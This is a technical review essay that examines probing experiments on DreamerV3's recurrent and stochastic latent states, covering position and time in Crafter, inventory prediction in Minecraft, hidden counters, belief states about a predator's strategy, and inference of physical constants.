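The researchers trained DreamerV3 with its default settings and saved an image, the player's coordinates and an "episode count" every 100 steps. They later passed the images through the model and saved *h* and *z*, which gave 9,712 samples. They trained the probes on a random 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest. The linear probe was a ridge regression with 12 candidate penalties, and the nonlinear probe was a two-layer network with 256 hidden units. The table gives R² for two stages of training, labelled 1.1 and 1.6.

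| | *h*, linear | *h*, nonlinear | *z*, linear | *z*, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, stage 1.1 | −0.0004 | −0.0010 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Position, stage 1.6 | −0.0034 | −0.0049 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Time, stage 1.1 | −0.0005 | −0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0056 |
| Time, stage 1.6 | −0.0023 | −0.0045 | −0.0009 | −0.026 |

The stages are probably measured in millions of steps. According to the text, the whole training run is 16 million steps, but 9,712 samples at one per 100 steps correspond to just under one million. The paper also labels both sets of time scores as nonlinear. The first set is presumably linear, as it is for position, and the table here lists it that way.

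Even the better position scores correspond to large errors. At stage 1.1, the linear probe on *z* was off by an average of 7.5 cells per coordinate. The probe on *h* was off by 8.5 cells, no better than a fixed guess.

Nonaka and colleagues conclude that DreamerV3 fails to store useful representations of space and time that probes can consistently recover, but that *z* represents them better than *h* does. They also conclude that *h* contains them in nonlinear form, because the nonlinear probe improved the scores for *h*.

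The table contradicts the last conclusion. For position, the nonlinear probe's average score on *h* was lower than the linear probe's at both stages. For time, it was higher at one stage, by 0.00014, and lower at the other. All eight scores for *h* are effectively zero, so the nonlinear probe brought no real improvement. The other two conclusions depend on what a Crafter frame shows and on how the frames went through the model.

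### What a Crafter frame shows

The game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) describes the agent's only input as an image of 64 by 64 pixels that shows the map from above, with the inventory below it. The view of the map is always centered on the player and reaches four cells to the west and east and three to the north and south, so the agent sees 63 of the 4,096 cells at a time, or about 1.5% of the map.

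The view is egocentric, so it shows where things are relative to the player. A lake two cells to the left looks the same whether the player stands at (20, 40) or at (45, 12). Nonaka and colleagues used absolute coordinates as targets, measured from a corner of the map. The agent never sees these coordinates. The game gives them to researchers as extra information, which Hafner suggests using to test what a model has learned about the environment's state.

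Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so a model can't learn absolute positions from landmarks, as it could if the map stayed the same. Hafner's code for the game derives each world's random seed from the episode number, so the lakes in one episode give no information about the lakes in the next.

The comparison with language models fails here because a Crafter scene has no fixed coordinates for a network to learn. A language model can learn the latitude of Paris as a fact about Paris, since the latitude is the same in every sentence that mentions the city.

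### Position as a sum of moves

An agent with a memory can still work out its coordinates, because the code always puts the player at the centre of the map, at (32, 32). From there, the position is a running sum:

$$
p_t=(32,32)+\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} m_k\,d(a_k).
$$

Here $d(a_k)$ is one cell in the direction of the action $a_k$, or zero if the action isn't a move, and $m_k$ is 1 if the move succeeded and 0 if a tree, water, stone or an animal blocked it. A player that walks against a tree for five steps stays in the same cell, so the model can't track the player's position by adding up the actions alone. It also has to detect whether the scenery shifted.

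With the full history, the highest achievable R² is 1 or very close to it, since the frames usually show whether a move succeeded. It is less clear whether training encourages DreamerV3 to compute the sum of the moves. Its loss rewards predicting the next frame, and remembering that a lake lies twelve cells to the west helps with that, but this is again a relative position. The absolute coordinates affect the image only near the edge of the map. A model could therefore remember its surroundings very well and still do badly on a probe for *x* and *y*.

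### Where the score of z could come from

A single frame contains some information about absolute position. The most direct cue is the edge of the map, because the game draws cells beyond it in plain grey. A player within four columns of the western edge sees a grey strip on the left, which means the player is about 30 cells west of the centre.

Such frames don't have to be common to produce the reported score. In Nonaka and colleagues' data, a fixed guess has a root-mean-square error of 11.6 cells per coordinate, so the variance is about 135. If a share $q$ of the frames shows the western or eastern edge, and a probe guesses ±30 cells for those frames and the centre for all others, then

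$$
R^2\approx\frac{q\cdot 30^2}{135}.
$$

An R² of 0.22 requires a $q$ of only 0.033, or one frame in thirty. The same holds for the northern and southern edges.

Other cues are weaker. The player's sprite faces the direction of its last attempted move, and a player that has been walking west is more likely to be in the west. Terrain gives some indication of distance from the start, because the world generator surrounds the starting point with grass. But stone and water don't indicate which side of the centre the player is on, so on average they don't help to predict *x* or *y*.

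The random split may also have raised the score. A 500-step episode contributes about five frames of the same map, and the split usually put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

So *z* could reach its score without any memory of past moves. The encoder's output would have been a good baseline. Nonaka and colleagues list the encoder among the parts of the model they wanted to examine, but they report no scores for it.

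### Why h scored zero

The same visible cues make the zero score of *h* suspicious. Although $h_t$ doesn't include the current frame, it does include the previous one, through $z_{t-1}$. The player moves at most one cell per step, so if there was a grey strip on the left one step ago, there is almost certainly one now. The model needs this information in $h_t$ because its prior predicts the next $z$ from $h_t$. If a probe can read the position from $z_{t-1}$ with an R² of 0.22, it should be able to read it from $h_t$ with nearly the same score, even if DreamerV3 doesn't track position by adding up moves. The missing frame would add an error of at most one cell.

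A lack of long-term memory is thus not enough to explain a score of zero. If a working world model had processed the preceding frames, a score of zero would mean that *h* had lost even the rough position visible a moment earlier.

The paper's description of the procedure suggests a simpler explanation. Nonaka and colleagues write that they collected the activations by "passing randomly sampled image vectors from Crafter through the model". They had saved only one frame in 100, so they no longer had the frames immediately before each sample. If they treated every image as the start of a new episode, the model began each time from the same initial state, with no previous observation. The recurrent network then produced the same $h$ for every image, and no probe could recover the player's position from it. If they also supplied the last action, $h$ was one of a few vectors.

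The posterior combined this constant *h* with the image, so *z* would have contained whatever the encoder extracted from that one frame. Under this procedure, the experiment compares a vector computed with the image to one computed without it, and the result would be much the same for any RSSM, however good its memory.

The size of the scores is roughly what one would expect from a probe with a constant input. Such a probe always predicts the mean of its training data. The mean of the test data differs slightly by chance, which makes R² a little negative. With 7,770 training and 1,942 test samples, the expected value is

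$$
-\left(\frac{1}{1942}+\frac{1}{7770}\right)\approx-0.0006.
$$

At stage 1.1, the linear scores of *h* were −0.00065 for *x* and −0.00006 for *y*, which fits well. At stage 1.6, they were −0.0059 and −0.0009. The stage 1.6 score for *x* is lower than chance would usually produce, so *h* may have varied there for reasons unrelated to position. This could happen if the researchers passed the images through the model in random order without resetting it. *h* would then contain traces of an unrelated frame from another place or episode, which would be just as useless for finding the player.

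The paper doesn't state whether the model was reset between images, but its code could show this. Until someone checks the code, the zero score is better evidence about the procedure than about DreamerV3's memory.

Better-controlled evidence, though none of it concerns coordinates in Crafter, also makes it unlikely that *h* is uninformative in general. In Bao's pendulum models, which processed each video frame by frame, a quantity computed from *h* alone closely followed the pendulum's energy. In Memory Maze, the latent state held information about out-of-view walls that could only have come through *h*. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* found small subnetworks that DreamerV3 uses to store memories and act on them. One of them retained full task performance with 0.16% of the model's parameters.

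### The time scores

A frame reveals more about time than about position. Crafter's daylight follows a cycle of 300 steps,

$$
\text{daylight}(t)=1-\left|\cos\!\left(\pi\left(\frac{t \bmod 300}{300}+0.3\right)\right)\right|^3,
$$

which is brightest at step 60 and darkest at step 210. Brightness alone is ambiguous, because steps 150 and 270 are equally dim, one at dusk and the other at dawn, and the cycle then repeats. The inventory adds a second clock. While the player is awake, its food level falls by one point every 26 steps, its drink level every 21 and its energy every 31, until it eats, drinks or sleeps.

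In an early frame, these cues can be quite precise. If the player hasn't eaten yet, its food level narrows the time to a window of 26 steps, and guessing the middle of that window gives a typical error of 7.5 steps. DreamerV3's decoder has to redraw both the darkness and the inventory, so *z* should contain at least part of this information. A probe for elapsed steps should therefore have scored well above zero on *z*, even with the history removed, but neither probe did.

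The target was probably the number of episodes played so far, not the number of steps elapsed. Nonaka and colleagues call it elapsed time in one place and the "episode count" in others, and Crafter's code keeps separate counters for steps within the current episode and episodes played. A frame from episode 40 contains no sign of the previous 39, except perhaps that the agent plays a little better. DreamerV3 also starts each episode with a fresh memory, so it can't carry the count over. The highest achievable R² would therefore be close to zero for both *h* and *z*.

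The reported errors offer a way to check this. When a predictor always guesses the mean, the ratio of its average absolute error to its root-mean-square error depends on the target's distribution. If all values in a range are equally common, the ratio is $\sqrt{3}/2\approx0.87$. The ratio was $65.9/75.6\approx0.87$ at stage 1.1 and 0.86 at stage 1.6. Those errors fit a target spread evenly over about 260 values, as an episode counter that rises steadily during training would be. Elapsed steps would be spread evenly only if nearly all episodes were about equally long, because every episode has a step 10 but only the longer ones have a step 250.

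The number of episodes fits less easily. If 260 episodes filled a million steps, they would average more than 3,700 steps each, which is very long for a game in which the player starves without food. Several copies of the game running in parallel, each with its own counter, would explain this. It therefore remains uncertain what the target was, but on either reading the zeros are poor evidence about how well DreamerV3 tracks time. Either the model couldn't have inferred the target, or the test missed information visible in the image.

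### An experiment with whole episodes

A better test would keep every frame and action of each episode and run the frozen model through them in order from the first frame, without resetting it. *StarWM* (2026) used this procedure in another environment, with 500 episodes of 200 steps for training the probes. Its probes took *h* and *z* joined into one vector as input, as did those of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider. Neither study can therefore replace the comparison of *h* and *z* that Nonaka and colleagues attempted, and other published scores for each part separately seem to be scarce. Once the latent states are saved, it would take little extra work to run the probes on *h*, on *z* and on both together.

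The natural target is the player's displacement from its starting point, in cells east and south. In standard Crafter this differs from the absolute coordinates only by the constant 32, so the R² is the same. But using displacement makes clear what the model has to compute, and it lets the experimenter move the starting point so that the grey edge of the map no longer reveals the displacement. It would also be useful to predict displacement over the last 5, 20 or 100 steps. If the model keeps track of the player's movements only for a while, R² will be high over short periods and lower over longer ones, and may be close to zero for displacement since the start of the episode.

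With the data split by episode, four baselines would separate the possible explanations:

- the encoder's output for the current frame, to measure visible cues
- the same latent states computed after a reset at every frame, which should reproduce Nonaka and colleagues' scores if the suspicion about their procedure is right
- the plain sum of the attempted moves, ignoring obstacles
- an RSSM with random weights

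If DreamerV3 relies only on visible cues, *h*, *z* and the encoder should all score around 0.2, and all three should fall towards zero on frames that don't show the edge of the map. If it keeps a running sum, *h* should score far above the encoder even in the middle of the map. It would be stronger evidence if *h* also beat the sum of attempted moves, since it could only do so if it encodes which moves failed.

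A high score for *h* and a low one for *z* would mean that the recurrent memory holds the position and the posterior doesn't copy it into the code for the current frame. This is plausible, because the decoder and the policy receive *h* anyway. A high score for *z* and a low one for *h* would be hard to explain for anything the current frame doesn't show, since *z* can only get such information from *h*.

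The time probe should predict the number of steps since the episode began and, separately, the phase of the daylight cycle, expressed as a sine and a cosine. Tracking the phase helps DreamerV3 predict whether the next frame will be lighter or darker, but counting the days would help little. A frame at dusk and one at dawn can be equally dim, so if a probe on *h* can tell steps 150 and 270 apart and a probe on the encoder can't, the extra information must come from memory.

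## Inventories and health in Crafter and Minecraft

Crafter never shows the player's coordinates, but the inventory below the map shows health, food, drink, energy, materials and tools. These appear as icons and digits, which the agent has to learn to read. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 receives the same kind of information as numbers and trains to reproduce them. A person can therefore read the Minecraft inventory from one of the model's prediction heads, but in Crafter they need the reconstructed image or a probe.

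### Minecraft's numerical inputs

DreamerV3's task in Minecraft is to obtain a diamond. It gets one point the first time in an episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to the diamond itself. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, list what the agent receives at every step:

- a first-person image of 64 by 64 pixels
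- the current count of each of more than 400 items
- the highest count of each item so far in the episode
- the item the player is holding
- health, hunger and breath

The highest counts reduce how much the model has to remember. If a player turns its only log into planks, it has no logs left, but the highest count still shows that it once had one. The reward head can therefore use the current input to determine whether the player has already received the point for its first log.

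A three-layer network encodes the numbers, and another three-layer network predicts them from *h* and *z*. Both work on a compressed scale:

$$
\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1),\qquad
\mathrm{symexp}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\big(e^{|x|}-1\big).
$$

If $y$ is the true count and $f$ the network's output, the loss and the predicted count are

$$
\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\big(f(h_t,z_t)-\mathrm{symlog}(y)\big)^2,\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{symexp}\big(f(h_t,z_t)\big).
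$$

Symlog converts a stack of 64 cobblestones to ln 65 ≈ 4.17. If the network outputs 4.10, the predicted count is $e^{4.10}-1$, or about 59. If it predicts 0 instead of 64, the loss (half the squared error) is 8.7 with symlog and 2,048 without it. Hafner and colleagues use symlog to prevent large values from dominating the gradients.

The transform also affects which counts a reader can trust. Missing the player's first diamond adds 0.24 to the loss, but mistaking 64 cobblestones for 63 adds about 0.00012, or 2,000 times less. The head should therefore be accurate about whether the player has an item at all but imprecise about large stacks. This may matter for crafting, since a furnace takes eight cobblestones and confusing seven with eight adds 35 times less to the loss than missing the diamond.

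### The inventory in imagined rollouts

Reading the current inventory from this head shows little, because the model has just received the same numbers as input. In an imagined rollout the model doesn't receive them, so the head can only be right if the model has predicted how the actions change the inventory. Suppose the player has three logs. Crafting planks from one of them leaves two logs and four planks in the simulator's inventory, and crafting a table then leaves two logs and a table. A model that adds the table but doesn't remove the planks has learned only part of the rule.

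To test this, an experimenter would give the model part of a recorded episode, continue with only the recorded actions, and compare the predicted counts with the simulator's at every step. The test needs no probe, but accuracy over all entries would be a misleading score. A player with 8 kinds of item has none of the other 392 or more, so a head that always predicted zero would be right for about 98% of entries. Repeating the last inventory the model saw would score even higher, because most steps don't change the inventory. The informative cases are the steps where the simulator's counts change and the failed attempts to craft something without the materials, where the counts should stay the same.

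Some changes are also much easier to predict than others. Crafting follows fixed rules, but whether the agent finds iron behind the next block depends on terrain it hasn't seen.

When the latent state does not determine a count, the head's prediction can be misleading because a squared loss favours the average on the symlog scale. If zero and one diamond are equally likely, the best output is 0.35, which converts to 0.41 diamonds, and a reader can recognise the fraction as a sign of uncertainty. If zero and 64 cobblestones are equally likely, the prediction is about seven, which looks like an ordinary count. Sampling many rollouts would help if *z* settles on one outcome in each, because the predictions would then form two groups.

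Hafner and colleagues published Minecraft rollouts in which the model sees 5 frames and predicts the next 45, but they show only images and report no accuracy for the inventory counts. At 20 steps per second, 45 steps last just over two seconds, and the 15-step rollouts that train the policy last three quarters of a second. These rollouts are long enough to test crafting an item or breaking a block, which the environment speeds up, but too short to test crafting a whole chain of tools.

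### Reading numbers from Crafter's image

A Crafter frame is 64 pixels wide and shows nine map cells across, so each cell is about seven pixels wide. Each inventory slot is about the same size and holds both an icon and a digit, so a 5 and a 6 differ by a few pixels.

One way to read the model's inventory is to decode the latent state into an image and compare each digit with the one the game displays. If the model's prediction is uncertain, the decoder may produce a blur of two digits. Another way is to train a probe for each item on the exact counts from the game's records. Both methods are worth using on the same latent states, because if the probe predicts the right count where the decoder produces a blur, the latent state contains the information and the decoder fails to render it.

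A brief search found no published probe or decoder accuracy for the inventories of Dreamer agents in Crafter, Minecraft or Craftax, a faster remake of Crafter.

The closest available figure is DreamerV3's image reconstruction error. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, measured a pixel error of 0.000522 for DreamerV3 in Crafter. Replacing its single vector *z* with a 4 by 4 grid of codes, each covering part of the image, reduced the error to 0.000231 and raised the game score from 34.9% to 40.4%. In the 5 frames with the highest error out of 1,024, DreamerV3 had failed to reproduce diamonds and a skeleton's arrows. The decoder evidently loses small objects on the map, and inventory digits are even smaller. But digits always appear in the same place and in the same few shapes, which should make them easier to encode than a moving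 arrow.

The reported average error is compatible with either an excellent or a rather unreliable reading of the inventory. Suppose that the error is a mean over colour values between 0 and 1, and that a wrong digit turns five black pixels white. This would add 15 to the summed squared error of a frame with 12,288 values, or about 0.0012 to its mean. If DreamerV3 made this mistake in one frame out of ten, its average error would rise by 0.00012, less than a quarter of the reported total.

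The agents' success rates don't show whether their latent states record the inventory correctly either. Making an iron pickaxe requires wood, coal and iron in the inventory and a table and furnace nearby. In Burchi and Timofte's comparison, the largest DreamerV3 collected iron in 32.6% of episodes but never made the pickaxe, while their agent, EMERALD, made one in 41.5%. DreamerV3 might have misread its inventory. But Δ-IRIS, which was designed for accurate reconstructions, collected iron in 76.6% of episodes and never made the pickaxe either, so agents must also fail for other reasons.

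### Displayed and hidden quantities

All the quantities so far are part of the current input, but both simulators also keep hidden ones.

| | Crafter | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| In the current input | health, food, drink, energy and item counts, as an image | health, hunger, breath, item counts and highest counts, as numbers |
| Recoverable only from the history | the hunger counter, some achievements already unlocked | the contents of a closed chest that the player has filled |
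| Not recoverable | ores in places the player hasn't seen | the contents of a chest that the player has never opened |

Crafter's food level depends on a hidden hunger counter, which rises by one on every waking step. On the 26th step, the food level drops by one and the counter returns to zero. The food display looks the same whether the counter is at 3 or 24, although the next drop is 23 steps away in the first case and 2 in the second. A model that observed the last drop can infer the counter's value from the number of steps since then.

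A probe for the counter would test whether the latent state tracks the time since a visible event. A fixed guess would typically be off by 7.5 steps, and a probe that is typically off by two steps would have an R² of 0.93. Hafner does not list the counter among the extra information for researchers, so they would have to record it from inside the game. Reconstructing it from the food level would be riskier, because sleep and meals disturb the schedule.

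The probe needs a memoryless encoder as a baseline, since the other displays can narrow down the hunger counter's value. Suppose the player hasn't eaten, drunk or slept yet, and its food is one point below the starting level, its drink two points and its energy one point. Drink falls every 21 steps and energy every 31, so the game must be between steps 42 and 51, and the hunger counter between 16 and 25. A single frame therefore rules out more than half of the counter's possible values. This shortcut stops working once the player has eaten and drunk at different times, so later frames are a better test of memory.

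It's not obvious that DreamerV3 would learn to count. If the stochastic state encodes the displayed food level and the model ignores the counter, its best prior gives a drop a probability of 1/26 at every step. The average cost in the KL term is

$$
\frac{1}{26}\left[\ln 26+25\ln\frac{26}{25}\right]\approx 0.16\ \text{nats per step}.
$$

DreamerV3's threshold of 1 nat makes counting even less worthwhile. If nothing else in the frame were uncertain, the prior could assign a 40% probability to a drop at every step without penalty, because the divergence would be 0.92 nats when the drop came and 0.51 when it didn't. Animals move at random and new terrain comes into view, which often takes the total above the threshold. A wrong prediction about food adds to the KL loss only when this happens, so there is only a small incentive to count.

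Imagined rollouts can test whether the model tracks the hunger counter without using a probe. In a 15-step rollout, the displayed food level should drop at the sixth step if the counter starts at 20, and should not drop if it starts at 5. A model that predicts drops at the average rate, regardless of the counter, would produce at least one drop in about 44% of rollouts from either start. If a probe can read the counter but the imagined drops come at random times, the latent state contains the information but the model doesn't use it to predict food.

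Crafter's achievements would make a good comparison with the hunger counter. The agent gets a point the first time in an episode that it does each of 22 things, such as eating a cow or waking up after a sleep. The image doesn't list past achievements, so to predict the reward for eating a cow, the model has to store whether the player has already eaten one. Storing this directly lowers the reward loss, unlike storing the hunger counter. The game reports achievement counts, so researchers could train a probe for each achievement. If the probes could recover past achievements but not the hunger counter, this would suggest that DreamerV3 mainly stores hidden variables that help it predict reward.

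Minecraft's saturation is similar to the hunger counter. It is a hidden reserve that determines how fast the hunger level falls. Saturation depends on what the player has eaten, so two players with the same hunger level can have different reserves. The model receives the hunger level but not the saturation.

A closed chest is a simpler test of memory. Suppose the player puts five iron ingots into a chest, closes it and walks away. The inventory now shows no iron, but the record of the highest count so far still shows five, so a probe could guess that the ingots are in the chest without using the model's memory. To rule this out, the experimenter could use two identical chests and have the player put the iron into the left one in half of the episodes and the right one in the other half. The later inputs would then be the same apart from the view, so the probe would need the model's memory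 to identify the chest that holds the iron. The experimenter would probably have to extend DreamerV3's environment for this, because its inventory actions cover crafting and equipping items but not storing them.

Findings about the RSSM don't automatically carry over to Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). Dreamer 4 replaces the RSSM with two transformers, one that compresses video frames and one that predicts the compressed frames, so it has no *h* and *z* to compare. It also plays Minecraft from raw pixels, so it has to read the inventory from the image, as in Crafter.

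## Hidden variables: a predator's strategy and unseen physical constants

The history can determine some hidden variables exactly, such as Crafter's hunger counter, but others never become certain. If a predator switches at random between two hunting strategies, its movements can only show that one strategy is more likely than the other. A latent state can then hold at best a belief, which is a probability for each strategy given the history. Even a perfect belief will sometimes favour the wrong strategy, so researchers should score a probe against the belief as well as the true value.

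### Scoring a probe against a belief

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives the standard way to compute a belief in an environment with known rules. Write $b_t(s)$ for the probability that the hidden variable has the value $s$ at step $t$. Each step then has two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{prediction:}\quad & \bar b_t(s)=\sum_{s'} p(s\mid s',a_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s')\\
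\text{update:}\quad & b_t(s)\propto p(o_t\mid s)\,\bar b_t(s)
\end{aligned}
$$

The prediction allows for the chance that the variable has changed, and the update gives more weight to values that make the new observation likely.

Suppose a predator is at first equally likely to chase the agent or to intercept it, and the moves it then makes are three times as likely if it is chasing. The probability that it is chasing is now 75%. If the predator has a 10% chance of switching strategy at each step, the probability that it will be chasing at the next step is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If its next move is twice as likely under interception, the odds of chasing to intercepting become 0.70 to 0.60, and the probability of chasing falls to 54%.

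When the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of chasing, a probe can name the right strategy at most 75% of the time, by always answering "chase". The ceiling on R² is even lower. Suppose all test moments have 3 to 1 odds, half in favour of chasing and half in favour of intercepting. With the strategies coded as 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25, and a perfect belief leaves 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 of that unexplained. A probe that recovered this belief perfectly would therefore have an R² of 0.25 against the true strategy, but 1 against the belief.

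Accuracy also can't show whether the latent state holds the odds of each strategy, because a latent state that recorded only the more likely one would also reach 75%. An experimenter who knows the switching rule can avoid both problems by computing the exact belief and training the probe to predict it. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) introduces this approach, using a linear map from small transformers' activations to exact beliefs about a process with three hidden states. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends it to existing language models and adds controls, including shuffled beliefs and next-token probabilities.

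The next-token control has a counterpart for the predator. If $b$ is the belief in a chase, the probability of a particular next move $m$ is

$$
p(m)=b\,p(m\mid\text{chase})+(1-b)\,p(m\mid\text{intercept}).
$$

For given positions, the forecast of the predator's next move is linear in $b$, so $b$ could be decoded from a latent state that contained only that forecast and no separate belief. A better test uses moments when both strategies predict the same move, because the forecast then doesn't depend on $b$. If the agent stands still, for example, a chasing predator and an intercepting one both head straight for it, but the belief formed from earlier moves will be needed to predict the predator's path once the agent runs.

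A belief probe can't detect overconfidence in the model. If the model treated odds of 3 to 1 as near certainty, the probe would learn to map that near certainty to 75%. The overconfidence would show only in the model's imagined rollouts. In the example above, the predator should be chasing at the first imagined step in about 70% of rollouts.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) tested whether recurrent networks come to encode beliefs when they learn to estimate future reward. As training went on, the hidden states shared more information with the exact belief about variables that matter for control, and less with the belief about irrelevant ones. A Dreamer world model also has to predict observations, so it may keep beliefs that the reward alone would not require.

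### A predator that chases or intercepts

Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, studied this kind of uncertainty in SimpleTag, a simple pursuit game where the agent has to evade three predators. A predator within a set radius of the agent switches at random between chasing and intercepting, so its future position has two separate likely values.

The baseline follows DreamerV3's design but uses a Gaussian stochastic state instead of a categorical one. Wong suspected that a single Gaussian would average the two possibilities, much as a model unsure whether an obstacle will pass on the left or the right might predict the middle. ProbDreamer instead keeps K copies of the latent state, called particles, during imagination. Each particle has its own *h* and *z* and follows its own rollout, so one could predict a chase while another predicts an interception. A "Full" version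 also branches particles into N candidate actions and keeps the branches with the best combination of predicted value and disagreement within an ensemble of priors.

Wong searched for good settings in 150 runs and tested six finalists on 100 fixed episodes, with five random seeds each. A perfect score is 0.

| Agent | Particles (K) | Actions per particle (N) | Imagined steps | Score (mean ± standard deviation over seeds) |
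|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 16 | −9.21 ± 0.80 |
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 10 | −9.74 ± 0.79 |
| ProbDreamer Lite | 2 | 1 | 10 | −8.79 ± 0.68 |
| ProbDreamer Lite | 4 | 1 | 22 | −9.43 ± 1.57 |
| ProbDreamer Full | 2 | 4 | 10 | −53.78 ± 12.14 |
| ProbDreamer Full | 8 | 1 | 22 | −26.84 ± 23.03 |

Wong reports that two particles improved the score by 4.5%, won on four of five seeds and lowered the variance of returns by 28%. These effects are small for five seeds. The best ProbDreamer and the best baseline differ by 0.42, slightly less than the standard error of about 0.47. Against the baseline with the same 10-step rollouts, the difference is 0.95, or two standard errors. The 28% figure matches the spread between seeds in the table. If both agents had the same true spread and normally distributed scores, two samples of five seeds would differ in spread by at least this much about three-quarters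 of the time.

Wong did not probe for the predator's strategy, compare the agents' beliefs with an exact belief, or count how many imagined predators chase or intercept. Besides the scores, the only evidence about the agents' beliefs is gameplay footage, in which ProbDreamer reacted quickly when a predator changed strategy, while the baseline tended to "freeze momentarily". Wong takes this as a sign that the baseline's Gaussian had averaged the two possible futures into one. But an agent might also hesitate because its belief is evenly split, or because its policy has learned a poor response to an accurate belief.

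The particles may not address the averaging problem. They exist only during imagination, and each still moves according to a Gaussian prior. In the Lite version, which neither branches nor prunes, two particles seem to amount to two imagined rollouts from each starting state instead of the baseline's one. If the prior favours an impossible middle path, it does so in both rollouts. *Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs* (Chen, Mu et al., 2022) gave an ordinary Dreamer four imagined rollouts per state on DeepMind Control tasks. The agent improved slightly on two tasks and got slightly worse on the others.

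Wong suggests that two particles worked best because the predators have two strategies. But three predators in range could have up to eight combinations of strategies. The study also does not report how often predators switch strategies. If a predator drew its strategy afresh at every step, its past moves would not help predict the next one, and the agent would have no lasting variable to infer.

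### Averaging in Gaussian and categorical latent states

The loss gives some reason to expect averaging in a Gaussian RSSM. Suppose that one coordinate of the posterior is close to −1 when the new image shows a chasing move and close to +1 when it shows an intercepting move, and that chasing has a probability of 75%. The Gaussian prior with the lowest average KL divergence matches the mean and variance of this mixture:

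$$
\mu=0.75\cdot(-1)+0.25\cdot 1=-0.5,\qquad \sigma\approx\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87.
$$

The Gaussian covers both outcomes, but it peaks at −0.5, a value that no real image produces. The rest of the network could correct for this by treating every sample below some threshold as a chase. The deterministic vector *h* can also store the belief itself, as the number 0.75. A Gaussian *z* therefore makes blended forecasts likely but not inevitable, and it doesn't show that the latent state has lost track of either strategy.

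Chen and colleagues saw such blends in a more direct test than Wong's. They trained models on handwritten digits that appear one pixel at a time, showed them the first 15 frames and had them predict the next 15. The Gaussian RSSM predicted blurred strokes that mixed different digits. Given the beginning of a 7, a model with a more flexible distribution, built from a chain of invertible transformations, sometimes predicted a clear 7 and sometimes a clear 3. The comparison rests on example images, but the averaging is visible in them. Wong's baseline may well average the predator's futures in the same way, although its scores and the footage are not enough to establish that.

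DreamerV3's categorical variables avoid this problem, because every sample picks either a class for chasing or a class for intercepting. But *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) points out a limitation that categorical variables don't remove: an RSSM predicts the parts of *z* independently of one another, given *h*. If two variables both depend on the strategy and each has the 75–25 split, they will disagree in

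$$
2\times0.75\times0.25=37.5\%
$$

of samples. The imagined predator might then have the position of a chaser and the speed of an interceptor. The model can avoid this by letting a single variable choose the strategy and having the others follow at the next step, through *h*.

Wong's result therefore applies only weakly to DreamerV3. DreamerV3 may mix strategies, but for a different reason and with different symptoms, and the study did not test a categorical version.

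### When a physical constant becomes recoverable

Gravity or the mass of a limb is in one respect easier to infer than a predator's strategy, because it stays the same throughout an episode. As evidence accumulates, the agent's belief can narrow to almost a single value, but only if the agent sees something that depends on the constant.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) demonstrates this with PokeWorld, in which a finger pushes an object around a flat arena. Each episode has a new mass, drag and contact stiffness, none of which affects how the object looks. A gliding object slows down as

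$$
|v(t)|=|v(0)|\,e^{-\gamma t},
$$

where $\gamma$ is the drag coefficient. Mass doesn't appear in the formula, so watching the object glide reveals its drag but not its mass. For that, the finger has to push it. The study first trains a network to recover each constant directly from 16-step windows of observations, then uses its R² as a rough ceiling for probes on latent states.

### Reading mass, friction and motor strength from DreamerV2

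No published study seems to have trained a probe for such a constant on the frozen latent states of an unmodified Dreamer agent. Byrd, Crandell and colleagues (2025), in *PrivilegedDreamer*, came closest, using a prediction head. They trained DreamerV2 for two million steps on five tasks, with measurements of the body and objects as input, and changed one or two constants between episodes:

| Task | Hidden constant | Range |
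|---|---|---|
| Walker run | ground friction | 0.05 to 4.5 |
| Pendulum swing-up | mass, relative to the standard value | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Throwing a ball | mass, relative to the standard value | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Sorting objects with a robot arm | mass, relative to the standard value | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Moving a point to a target | strength of each of two motors | 1 to 2 |

One version added only a head that predicted the constant from *h* and *z*. In the episodes that Byrd and colleagues plotted, its estimates settled on wrong values in the pendulum and point tasks. The full PrivilegedDreamer uses a separate recurrent network to estimate the constant and passes the estimate to the world model. Its estimates came within 5% of the true value after a few steps.

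The full model's success suggests that the observations contained enough information, and that the simple head failed because of the latent state or its training. The head failed even though its errors were used to train the latent state to encode the constant, so a frozen DreamerV2 without that training would probably do no better. The comparison is imperfect because the agents chose their own actions, and the better one may have moved in ways that revealed more about the constant.

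Knowing the constant mattered most where the goal depended on it. In the sorting task, where heavy objects belong on the left and light ones on the right, PrivilegedDreamer scored 555 and DreamerV2 scored 168. The simple head didn't help there, with a score of 88, but in Memory Maze a head for object positions greatly improved play.

### Why scores under varied physics reveal little

Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) compared agents by their returns in *Dreaming of Many Worlds*. They trained DreamerV3 on 100 values of a physical constant. One version had to infer the constant, and another received it as an input throughout the world model and policy. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained specifically for the given physics scores 1. The table shows results for the walker with image inputs and varied motor strength, over ten seeds.

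| Training | Score within the training range | Score outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard strength only | 0.959 | 0.461 |
| Varied, strength hidden | 0.947 | 0.571 |
| Varied, strength given | 0.994 | 0.623 |

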